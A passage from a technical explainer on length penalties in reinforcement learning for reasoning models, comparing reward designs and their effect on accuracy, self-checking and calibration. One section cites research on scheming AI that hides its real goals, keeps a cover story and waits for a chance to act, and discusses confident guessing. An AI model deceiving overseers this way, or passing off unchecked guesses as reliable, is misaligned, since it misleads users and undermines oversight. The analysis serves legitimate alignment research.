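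Reinforcement learning without a length penalty raised the distilled model's accuracy to 68.1%, 3.5 points higher than with the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy stayed close to the original model's because the gain from reinforcement learning offset most of the loss from shortening. DeepScaleR had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so it had no such gain to offset the loss. Many studies of length penalties start from distilled models and compare the result only with the original model, which understates how much accuracy is lost by shortening the reasoning.

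DeepScaleR lost the most accuracy on the easiest test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, it used 22% fewer tokens and its accuracy dropped by 3.6 points.

### Comparing an answer with other correct answers

An answer of 3,000 tokens is long for a simple sum and short for an olympiad problem. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, therefore measure length relative to the model's other correct answers to the same question:

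$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \left(1 - \alpha \, \sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{s}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the answer's length, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one two standard deviations longer scores 0.82.

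A correct answer scores at least $1 - \alpha$, so even a very long one scores higher than a wrong answer, which scores 0. An answer still unfinished at the 32,000-token limit has no result to mark, so it would also score 0.

Arora and Zanette prove that the model with the highest possible reward is still 100% accurate. The proof assumes that the model could learn to answer every question correctly. Real models can't, so training might increase their reward by shortening their answers even if they make a few more errors.

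They trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, its traces on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, its traces on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. Some of this shortening came from reinforcement learning itself, since traces also became shorter with $\alpha$ at 0. Compared with that run, the model trained with $\alpha$ at 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024.

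At 0.4, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped more, perhaps because the model had too little time to adapt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a different reward. The strongest penalty made answers much shorter but left little improvement over the starting model, while a penalty a third as strong kept most of the improvement.

### A token budget in the prompt

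Users may want to choose how long a model thinks. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained for this by adding an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each question, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. Their first version, L1-Exact, uses the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha \, |n^* - n|$$

where $n^*$ is the target, $n$ is the actual length and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model therefore has to fill its budget even when it could finish early. A correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens scores less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

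The second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha (n^* - n) + \delta,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is 0.5. A wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer scores 0.5 if its length equals the ceiling, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, the reward for a correct answer reaches 1 at about 1,667 tokens below the ceiling and 0 at about 1,667 tokens above it. Training also cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, and an answer unfinished by then earned nothing for correctness.

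L1's training started from the DeepScaleR model. On mathematics, its average output length was within about 3% of the requested length, and on other subjects within 20–40%. L1-Exact was about 1 point less accurate than a version of DeepScaleR trained under the same 4,000-token limit without a length reward, and L1-Max was as accurate as that version. This comparison isolates the effect of the length reward, but it doesn't show how much accuracy L1 lost relative to the original DeepScaleR, which was trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens.

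L1 did well when limited to short answers. At about 720 tokens per answer, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model of the same size, scored 41.0% at a similar length.

### A limit that tightens in rounds

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, put no price on tokens. They set a limit of $L$ tokens and discard whatever the model writes beyond it:

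$$R(Y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } Y \text{ contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer gets full marks at any length within the token limit, but it scores the same as a wrong answer if it goes one token over.

Hou and colleagues lowered the token limit in rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000, because a limit far below the model's usual length would leave few answers to reward. They saved versions of the model during each round and kept the one that wrote the least among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems was no more than a tenth below the original's. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks after all three rounds.

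| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The distilled model improved slightly, while the two models already trained with reinforcement learning got worse. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 78.8% to 72.5%. Lowering the token limit in rounds helped DeepScaleR, which scored only 61.7% when Hou and colleagues set the limit to 2,000 tokens from the start, but it did not help QwQ-32B.

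The models learned to write more briefly without learning the limit itself, and they still wrote more on hard problems. In testing, Hou and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, and the models averaged between 5,300 and 7,600 on AIME 2024.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A fixed length penalty may be too weak for easy questions and too strong for hard ones, a problem Peng and colleagues call a difficulty-penalty mismatch. Several methods judge difficulty by the model's success rate. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one, the Adaptive Length Penalty, which samples several answers to each question and penalises length more when more of them are correct.

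Peng and colleagues build this into the advantage. For a correct answer $i$,

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta \cdot \frac{n}{N} \left( r_i - \bar{r}_{-i} \right)$$

The term $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ compares the answer's correctness with that of the other answers, $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is, and $n$ of the $N$ answers are correct. The length score $r_i$ is the same squeezed measure that Arora and Zanette use, and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is its average over the other correct answers. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, length counts a quarter as much as it does when all 8 are correct. Wrong answers, including unfinished ones, have no length term.

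With this method, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model used 26% fewer tokens and its score rose from 65.0% to 68.5%, about the same as with reinforcement learning alone. DeepScaleR used 32% fewer tokens and its score fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

Peng and colleagues also wanted to fix what they call a diluted baseline. If $\rho$ is the share of answers that are correct and $\bar{L}$ is the correct answers' average length, then subtracting the group's average reward from the linear reward gives

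$$A_i = (1 - \rho) - \gamma \left( |o_i| - \rho \bar{L} \right)$$

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct, and those 2 average 8,000 tokens. The formula compares each of them with $\rho \bar{L}$, which is 2,000 tokens because the wrong answers lower the average. Peng and colleagues argue that this penalises correct answers too heavily, especially on hard questions.

The effect is probably milder than it sounds. For a correct answer of average length, the formula simplifies to $(1 - \rho)(1 - \gamma \bar{L})$. This is positive whenever the answer's own reward is positive and some of the other answers are wrong, so training still encourages the answer, but less strongly.

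Their tests also point more towards the mismatch. When they removed the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When they kept it but compared correct answers with the whole group, accuracy was 25.4%, and traces were longer on both benchmarks. So adjusting for difficulty seems to have protected accuracy, while correcting the baseline mainly saved tokens. The evidence is thin, though, since a drop of 4.6 points on AIME 2025 is between one and two problems.

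The designs so far treat the three kinds of answer as follows.

| Reward | Wrong answer | Long correct answer | Answer unfinished at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 0 | Loses a fixed amount per token and can fall below 0 | 0 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0 | Always above $1 - \alpha$ | 0 |
| L1-Exact | 0, minus the cost of missing the target | 1, minus the cost of missing the target | Same as a wrong answer |
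| L1-Max | 0 | Below 0.5 once over the ceiling | 0 |
| ThinkPrune | 0 | 1 if it fits within the limit | 0 |
| Peng and colleagues | No length term | Loses more on easy questions | Same as a wrong answer |

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes unfinished answers more heavily, giving any answer that exceeds the maximum length a score of −1, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer.

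### Why training can fail with a sensible reward

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Arora and Zanette noticed that this can cancel out the strength of the penalty. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer's advantage is

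$$\frac{\alpha / 2}{\alpha / \sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

This is the same whether $\alpha$ is 0.4 or 0.01, so even a tiny penalty pushes hard towards brevity on questions the model always gets right. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, length and accuracy both dropped quickly, so they left it out of their method. The division may also explain why the linear penalty did so much damage on GSM8K, since Peng and colleagues ran that penalty with GRPO.

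In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the training algorithm matters more than the shape of the length penalty. They trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a plain 4,000-token limit, giving any longer output a score of zero, and identified three problems.

The token limit makes rewards noisy, because many answers score zero only because they are unfinished. Advantages had a variance of 0.4 with a 4,000-token limit, compared with 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit. GRPO divides by each small group's standard deviation, which turns this noise into bias. Liu and colleagues instead divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3 points at the same answer length.

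GRPO also caps how far one update can raise a token's probability, and tokens past the cap don't contribute to the update. Only about 1% of tokens were excluded this way, but many were reflective words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". With these tokens excluded, the model's reasoning became less varied. Liu and colleagues raised the cap so that more of them contributed to training.

Finally, many questions did little to train the model to balance length and accuracy. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the questions. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of questions, mostly easy ones with very short answers, and the model settled at about 2,000 tokens when it could have used 4,000. Liu and colleagues replaced both kinds of question with others.

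With all three fixes, the model used 69% fewer tokens (2,405 on average, down from 7,747), and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. Other penalties, including L1-Max, gave different trade-offs between length and accuracy but did not clearly improve on the plain limit. When Liu and colleagues halved the limit for questions the model usually got right, it saved another 10% of tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

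This was a distilled model, so reinforcement learning may account for some of the gain. Liu and colleagues also tried a similar recipe on a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. After training, it used less than half as many tokens with the same average accuracy, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They suspect that public training problems are too easy for a model this good. Applying only the largest weight changes from training to the original model, at reduced strength, restored the AIME score and kept most of the token savings.

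Two studies from 2026 found other ways training can fail. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) gave correct answers a reward of 1 if they were no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if they were longer, while wrong answers scored 0. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average reward is about $0.75p$, which exceeds 0.5 once more than two thirds are correct. The longer correct answers then score below average, so training makes them less likely.

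The GPQA Diamond score of Vollmer's model, a small one built by a single researcher, fell from 43.9% after 40 steps of this training to 34.3% after 78, as more questions crossed the threshold. Vollmer proposes setting any negative advantage for a correct answer to zero, but did not repeat this run with the fix.

The choice of training questions also affects how long a model reasons. In an earlier stage, three quarters of Vollmer's training prompts were formatting and tool-use tasks that needed only a short answer, and none were science questions. The model learned to be brief in general. Its median trace on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, shrank from 13,857 tokens to 2,687, and accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.4%.

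In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained only on questions that a small model got right at most half the time. The model had too few correct answers to learn from, and its traces collapsed to very short lengths. The same thing happened when they excluded all wrong answers from training and penalised only correct answers that were too long. Length was then the only difference between rewarded and penalised answers, so the model learned to write short answers whether or not they were correct.

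Wu and colleagues had the best results with easier questions, many attempts at each, and a hard stop at the target length. A recipe based on these findings shortened Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2025 from 17,900 tokens to 12,800, while its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.1%. The training used only mathematics, but it also shortened reasoning in other subjects. On a private test covering ten domains, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model used 13% fewer tokens, and its score fell from 30.7% to 30.0%.

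### Does ordinary training make wrong answers longer?

A length penalty may partly be undoing something that reinforcement learning caused. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training lengthens wrong answers even if the extra reasoning doesn't help. Their main argument concerns Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm on which GRPO is based. PPO works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is roughly proportional to

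$$-\frac{R}{T (1 - \lambda)}$$

$R$ measures how far the final reward was above or below what the model's training system predicted, and it has the same sign as the reward. The setting $\lambda$, often 0.95, controls how far back from the end of the answer the reward's effect reaches. PPO averages the loss over all the tokens, so the final reward has less effect on each token in a long answer.

Suppose a wrong answer has an $R$ of −0.5. The formula gives a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000 tokens, so the longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer, $R$ is positive and the shorter answer has the lower loss.

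Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. The researchers also argue that in GRPO, a negative advantage for a wrong answer makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ends the answer, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point.

So growing traces, like those of R1-Zero, aren't proof that longer thinking helps the model. Some of the extra text may still lead to a correct answer, which training then rewards. GRPO also doesn't lengthen answers on every hard problem. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on problems the model never solved, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour was still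 affecting training, and short answers probably incur a smaller penalty under that term.

If failure lengthens answers and success shortens them, training on problems the model can sometimes solve should shorten its reasoning without any length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues tested this using PPO on eight problems. A correct answer in the required format scored 1 and a wrong one scored −0.5. A response with no answer in that format scored −1, which would include one that hit the length limit before answering.

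A distilled 7-billion-parameter model then used 40% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 72.1%. That average includes a 7.4-point gain on a multiple-choice science test, but accuracy fell on all three mathematics benchmarks. On MATH500 it fell from 92.9% to 90.3%, which means the model made over a third more errors.

### What developers disclose about released models

Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, was an early model whose developer described a length reward. Wu and colleagues give its formula, which first places each answer on a scale from the shortest in its group to the longest:

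$$\tilde{L} = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha (0.5 - \tilde{L}) & \text{if correct} \\ \min\big(0,\; \alpha (0.5 - \tilde{L})\big) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the value Wu and colleagues used, a correct answer scores 1.2 if it is the shortest in its group and 0.8 if it is the longest. A wrong answer scores 0 if its length is in the shorter half of the group's range and as low as −0.2 if it is in the longer half. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a small distilled model, this reward did best when the model could write only 2,000 tokens, but accuracy collapsed when the limit was 32,000.

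Later in 2025, the South Korean company Naver reported using both L1 rewards. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward and then about 100 with L1-Max, on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Reports from 2026 describe length penalties that exempt some answers. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, gives full reward to a successful attempt of up to $N$ tokens. A longer successful attempt of $n$ tokens scores $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$, so each doubling of the length lowers the score by the same amount. Failed attempts have no length penalty. An attempt that solves the task but reaches a limit on length, turns or time scores 0.5, whereas ThinkPrune would give it 0.

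Some developers now train one model to work at several levels of effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a numerical effort setting that changes the penalty per token during training. The penalty is highest at the lowest effort and falls exponentially as effort rises. In a simplified version of the calculation, the length that earns the most reward then grows linearly with the setting. Users can therefore trade token use against quality without a hard token limit.

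The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with an effort setting that limits how many tokens it can use on each attempt. An attempt that reaches the limit is cut off and earns no reward for correctness, and a linear penalty favours the shorter of two equally good solutions. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the finished model solved 41% of tasks on the first try at an effort of 512, up from 35% about four fifths of the way through training. The length penalty evidently didn't stop the model from getting better at using a large token budget. For models trained this way, results for accuracy or self-checking at one effort setting may not hold at another.

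## When does a length penalty reward skipping a check?

A check uses tokens whether or not it finds an error, so a length penalty rewards skipping it unless the expected gain from fixing errors outweighs the penalty on those tokens. The calculation below is a simplified illustration of when that happens and does not come from any of the papers. It uses the linear reward that Peng and colleagues tested, in which a correct answer earns 1, minus $\gamma$ for each token used, and a wrong answer earns 0.

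### The break-even point

Suppose a model has written $L$ tokens and reached an answer that is right with probability $p$. It can stop there, or spend another $n$ tokens on a check that raises the probability to $p + \delta$. Stopping earns $p(1 - \gamma L)$ on average, and checking earns $(p + \delta)(1 - \gamma(L + n))$. Checking earns more if

$$\delta \, (1 - \gamma(L + n)) > p \, \gamma \, n$$

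The left side is the reward gained from answers the check corrects. The right side is the reward lost to the check's extra length. This loss comes from answers that were already right, because a wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

With a price of 0.0001 per token, and 1,000 tokens each for the solution and the check, the condition becomes $\delta > 0.125p$.

| Chance the first answer is right | Gain the check must bring (points) | Share of errors it must fix |
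|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 40% | 5 | 8% |
| 60% | 7.5 | 19% |
| 80% | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 11.25 | Impossible |

When the first answer has a 90% chance of being right, a check can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points. At these settings, the length penalty for checking outweighs that gain, so even a check that caught every error would lower the model's expected reward. The same is true whenever the first answer has more than about an 89% chance of being right.

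The penalty therefore discourages checking most strongly on questions the model usually gets right. Kang and colleagues found that reflection fixed the largest share of errors on these questions. If we put their results from stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer on MATH500 into the formula, and treat every trace as average in length, the extra reasoning increases the expected reward only if the penalty for a full trace is less than about 6% of the reward for a correct answer. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the full trace can be no longer than about 1,200 tokens.

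Other rewards have different break-even points. If the length penalty also applied to wrong answers, the check in the table would have to raise accuracy by 10 points, however accurate the first answer was. Arora and Zanette's reward penalizes length less. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a check that takes an answer from average length to one standard deviation above it must raise accuracy by 4.9 points when the first answer is 90% likely to be right. Under a hard limit like ThinkPrune's, a check brings no penalty unless it pushes the answer over the limit, in which case the whole reward is lost.

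The formula applies to each question separately, so a model that could tell its uncertain answers from its confident ones would get the most reward by checking only the uncertain ones. That would be sensible, but it would miss errors in the confident answers. If answers that seem 95% certain are right 95% of the time, the penalty in this example rewards leaving all of them unchecked, including the one in 20 that is wrong.

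### The same check inside a GRPO group

GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, so the effect of the length penalty depends on those other answers. Suppose a short correct answer takes 1,000 tokens and a long one takes 3,000 because it includes checking. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, minus 0.0001 per token, the two receive 0.9 and 0.7. The table shows their advantages in two groups of four answers.

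| Group | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short and two long, all correct | +1.00 | −1.00 | None in the group |
| One short correct, one long correct, two wrong | +1.23 | +0.74 | −0.98 |

The long correct answers in the first group get an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong answers in the second group, regardless of what their extra 2,000 tokens contained. One long answer may have caught and fixed a mistake, while the other added up the same sum three times. In the second group, a long answer that fixed a mistake gets a positive advantage because other attempts at the question failed.

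A single wrong answer in a group can considerably reduce the penalty on long correct answers. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, eight of them short and seven long, each long answer gets an advantage of about −0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.5. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* notes that when nearly all of a group is correct, some correct answers may unavoidably get negative advantages, because a group's advantages sum to zero. Its method only requires the penalty to be small enough that a correct answer of average length does not get a negative advantage.

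Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, blame these negative advantages for the accuracy that models lose under length penalties. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and the penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. However, the example's rewards match Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha$ at 1, which is harsher than the formula allows. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, that answer's advantage would be about +0.86. The penalty must be extreme to make a correct answer's advantage negative when half the group's answers are wrong, but it can be mild when nearly all of them are right.

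Like Peng and colleagues' method, this one compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other, but it also keeps the training signal for every correct answer positive. It shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K by 77%, with a 1.1% loss in performance. The next-best method shortened answers by 68%, with a 4.3% loss.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse because it can cancel out the size of the penalty, as Arora and Zanette noticed. This always happens in groups of two, where *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference between the two rewards remains. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens would get advantages of +1 and −1.

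*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) considers how a length penalty affects training on questions the model always fails. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, two wrong answers get opposite advantages even when their lengths are almost identical, so all the model learns from the question is to be brief. With two answers, the advantage stays the same size as the lengths converge and the advantage per token of difference grows, although the paper describes the advantage itself as growing without limit. The paper proposes penalizing length only in correct answers. This works under either description, because two wrong answers then earn the same reward and have no effect on training.

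### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats each question separately, but a model's habits carry over from one question to another. If it learns to skip checks on easy problems, it may also skip them on hard ones, where checking would have increased its reward despite the length penalty. It could also keep checking easy problems because checking is rewarded on hard ones.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a collaborator, gives an example of a habit carrying over from training to a different task. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on mathematics problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha$ at 0.4. They then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. The original model recited and checked each word, and was right 94% of the time. After training, accuracy fell to 84%, and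 in half of its failures the model had gone through the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes.

The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. It comes from 100 attempts and compares the trained model with the model before any reinforcement learning, so the length penalty may not account for all of the drop. When the researchers told the trained model to work step by step, it went back to checking each word. Evidently it could still check but was less likely to do so.

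*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that standard GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by the answer's length. An advantage of −1 therefore affects each token of a 3,000-token answer a third as much as each token of a 1,000-token answer, which softens the pressure against long answers. The calculation assumes that an answer's length depends only on whether the model checked, but the same paper found that one small model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones.

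The calculation also doesn't show which tokens training will remove first. The model might keep the check and save more tokens by wording its steps concisely or choosing a better approach at the start.

### Guessing versus abstaining

Checking can also show a model that it doesn't know the answer. Under a reward that counts only correctness, knowing this doesn't increase its reward, because "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. Kalai and colleagues note that this holds even for models that reason at length or search for information.

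GRPO can strongly reinforce a lucky guess. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question it can't answer, and one guess happens to be right. With no length penalty, that guess gets an advantage of +3.87. Every other attempt gets −0.26, whether it ended in a wrong guess or "I don't know".

Guessing still earns more than abstaining under a length penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A 1,000-token answer with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.045 on average. But the penalty does discourage some checks. Suppose the model has an answer that is 40% likely to be right, and a 1,000-token check would reveal whether it is right but not what the correct answer is. If the reward depends only on correctness, checking doesn't change the model's average reward, since it should submit the answer either way. With the length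 penalty, the check lowers its average reward by 0.04.

The same check becomes valuable if mistakes are penalized more than abstaining. Under Kalai and colleagues' proposal with a confidence threshold of 50%, a mistake loses 1 point. Submitting the unchecked answer would then earn −0.24 on average, so the model should abstain if it can't check. If it can check, it should submit the answer when the check succeeds and abstain when the check fails, which earns 0.32 on average after the length penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the related approach of rewarding the model for saying "I don't know".

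A reward based only on correctness and length does not depend on how confident the model sounds, so an answer marked "95%" earns the same as an otherwise identical answer marked "60%". Caveats add a few tokens, so the length penalty slightly discourages hedging in words, but it does not encourage higher percentages. In Feron's tests on 100 ordinary chat requests, a language model judge found confident false claims about equally often with and without the length penalty.

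The reward would have to score stated confidence to affect it directly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes one way to do this, the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24 if it always states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it always states 100%.

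A model can become overconfident without stating higher confidence, for example if it keeps stating 90% while fewer checks lower its accuracy from 90% to 85%. Developers' reports may not show this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the documentation for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Does penalising computation favour honesty?

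AI alignment researchers have discussed a more general version of this problem in terms of a speed prior, which is a learning system's built-in preference for programs that need less computation. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that a strong preference of this kind favours shortcuts that work only in training. At the extreme, the fastest program is a table of memorised answers.

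Hubinger's other example is a program that learns to simulate spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres in the training data mostly collide with close neighbours, the program can save time by looking only for those collisions, but it then fails once the spheres mix. If the same holds for reasoning models, a length penalty will remove checks that the training problems rarely needed, and the harm will appear on problems unlike those in training. Hubinger also notes that sufficiently varied training data may prevent this by including enough cases where the full check matters.

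On this view, presenting an unchecked answer as reliable is another shortcut, and careful honesty is at a disadvantage because it takes more work. But deception also takes work. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a model hiding its real goals has to work out what to pretend, watch for a chance to act and keep its story consistent. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* likewise argues that penalising computation disfavours deceptive programs.

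Carlsmith roughly estimates that deciding to deceive might use 0.1% of a model's computation, an amount that other influences on training could easily outweigh. This estimate covers computation inside the model, while a length penalty applies only to written tokens. A confident guess also needs no hidden goal or cover story, so the extra computation needed for deception gives a model little reason to avoid guessing.

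How much computation an honest answer takes also depends on what the model has already worked out. Hubinger discusses a proposal to use a speed penalty to make a model report the information it has, instead of predicting what a person would believe. The honest report has an advantage because it can reuse computation the model has already done. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* replies that imitating the person could still take less computation unless the designer balances the penalty carefully. Similarly, a reasoning model that already has some internal sign of doubt about its answer can express that doubt in a few tokens, but if it needs a check to discover the doubt, it has to spend tokens on the check first.

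Some researchers try to design systems in which honesty takes little computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies a setup in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The honest side must be able to win with limited computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

A length penalty alone gives a model no reason to prefer a quick guess to an honest "I don't know", which is also very short. Feron's penalised models moved towards brief refusals when asked to help with fraud and deception, while the overall share of requests they refused changed little. But when a model can't answer a question, the reward for correctness favours guessing, because a guess will sometimes be right.

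## Does the training remove checking and backtracking?

With a length penalty, many checks should in theory lower the net reward. Researchers test whether models actually stop checking by comparing reasoning traces from before and after the training. They either label each sentence by its function or count words such as "wait" that often accompany a check.

### Labelling every sentence

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, made the most detailed comparison. Their framework, ThinkARM, builds on the work of Alan Schoenfeld, who studied recordings of people thinking aloud while they solved mathematics problems. It gives every sentence one of eight labels:

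- Read: restating the problem.
- Analyse: working out the concepts and structure involved.
- Plan: committing to a strategy.
- Implement: carrying out the calculations.
- Explore: trying out tentative ideas.
- Verify: testing whether a step or result is right.
- Monitor: remarking on how the work is going, for instance that it has become confusing.
- Answer: stating the solution.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5 label the 410,991 sentences in 15 models' answers to 100 olympiad-level problems. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, GPT-5 chose the same label 86% of the time. Its kappa score, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.83. Since GPT-5 labelled every model's answers in the same way, a consistent bias would partly cancel out in comparisons, but small differences between models may not mean much.

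The seven open reasoning models used 8.9% to 12.0% of their tokens for verification, compared with 3.4% to 4.8% for five ordinary language models.

### Verification falls faster than length

Li and colleagues then compared one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with three models trained to write less. L1 was trained to meet a token budget given in the prompt. ThinkPrune was trained under a token limit that tightened over time. The third model was trained with Arora and Zanette's reward for correct answers that are shorter than average.

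| Model | Total tokens | Verification tokens | Verification share | Fall in length | Fall in verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% | | |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% | 75% | 85% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% | 59% | 70% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% | 46% | 53% |

Written verification fell by a larger percentage than total length in all three models, but uniform shortening would account for most of the loss. If L1 had shortened every part of its reasoning by the same percentage, it would have kept about 279 verification tokens. It kept 170, which is 39% fewer. ThinkPrune kept 27% fewer than it would have under uniform shortening, and Arora and Zanette's model kept 13% fewer.

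Other kinds of reasoning shrank a lot too. L1 cut analysis by 83%, almost as much as verification, but cut restating the problem by only 45%. In Arora and Zanette's model, exploration shrank the most, by 64%.

None of the eight labels covers backtracking, so the closest evidence is the order of the labels. In an analyse–verify–analyse loop, the model works something out, tests it and returns to the analysis. A check at that point can change what the model does next, but the labels don't show whether it did.

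Li and colleagues measured how well the presence of each pattern in a trace distinguishes the original model from one trained to think less. Their measure, mutual information, is zero if the pattern is equally common in both models' traces. Among the patterns that L1 lost, the analyse–verify–analyse loop scored highest, at 0.38. It also scored highest for ThinkPrune, at 0.15. It was not among the top ten for Arora and Zanette's model, where the highest score was 0.10.

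Suppose that every trace from the original model contained the loop. Then, depending on the logarithm used to calculate the scores, L1's score of 0.38 would mean that 25% to 42% of its traces contained the loop, and ThinkPrune's score of 0.15 would mean that 63% to 73% of its traces did. But a short trace has less room for any three-part pattern, so any method of shortening the reasoning would remove some of these loops.

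Some of the lost checks may also have been more useful than others. In a separate analysis of 500 traces from five reasoning models, Li and colleagues looked for features that predicted a correct answer. Traces with a larger share of tokens devoted to verification were more often correct, as were traces in which the model stated an answer and then checked it. Answers were more often wrong when the model went straight from exploring an idea to verifying it, perhaps because it was testing ideas it hadn't yet worked out. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding or removing a check would change the result.

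### Did the models start from the same place?

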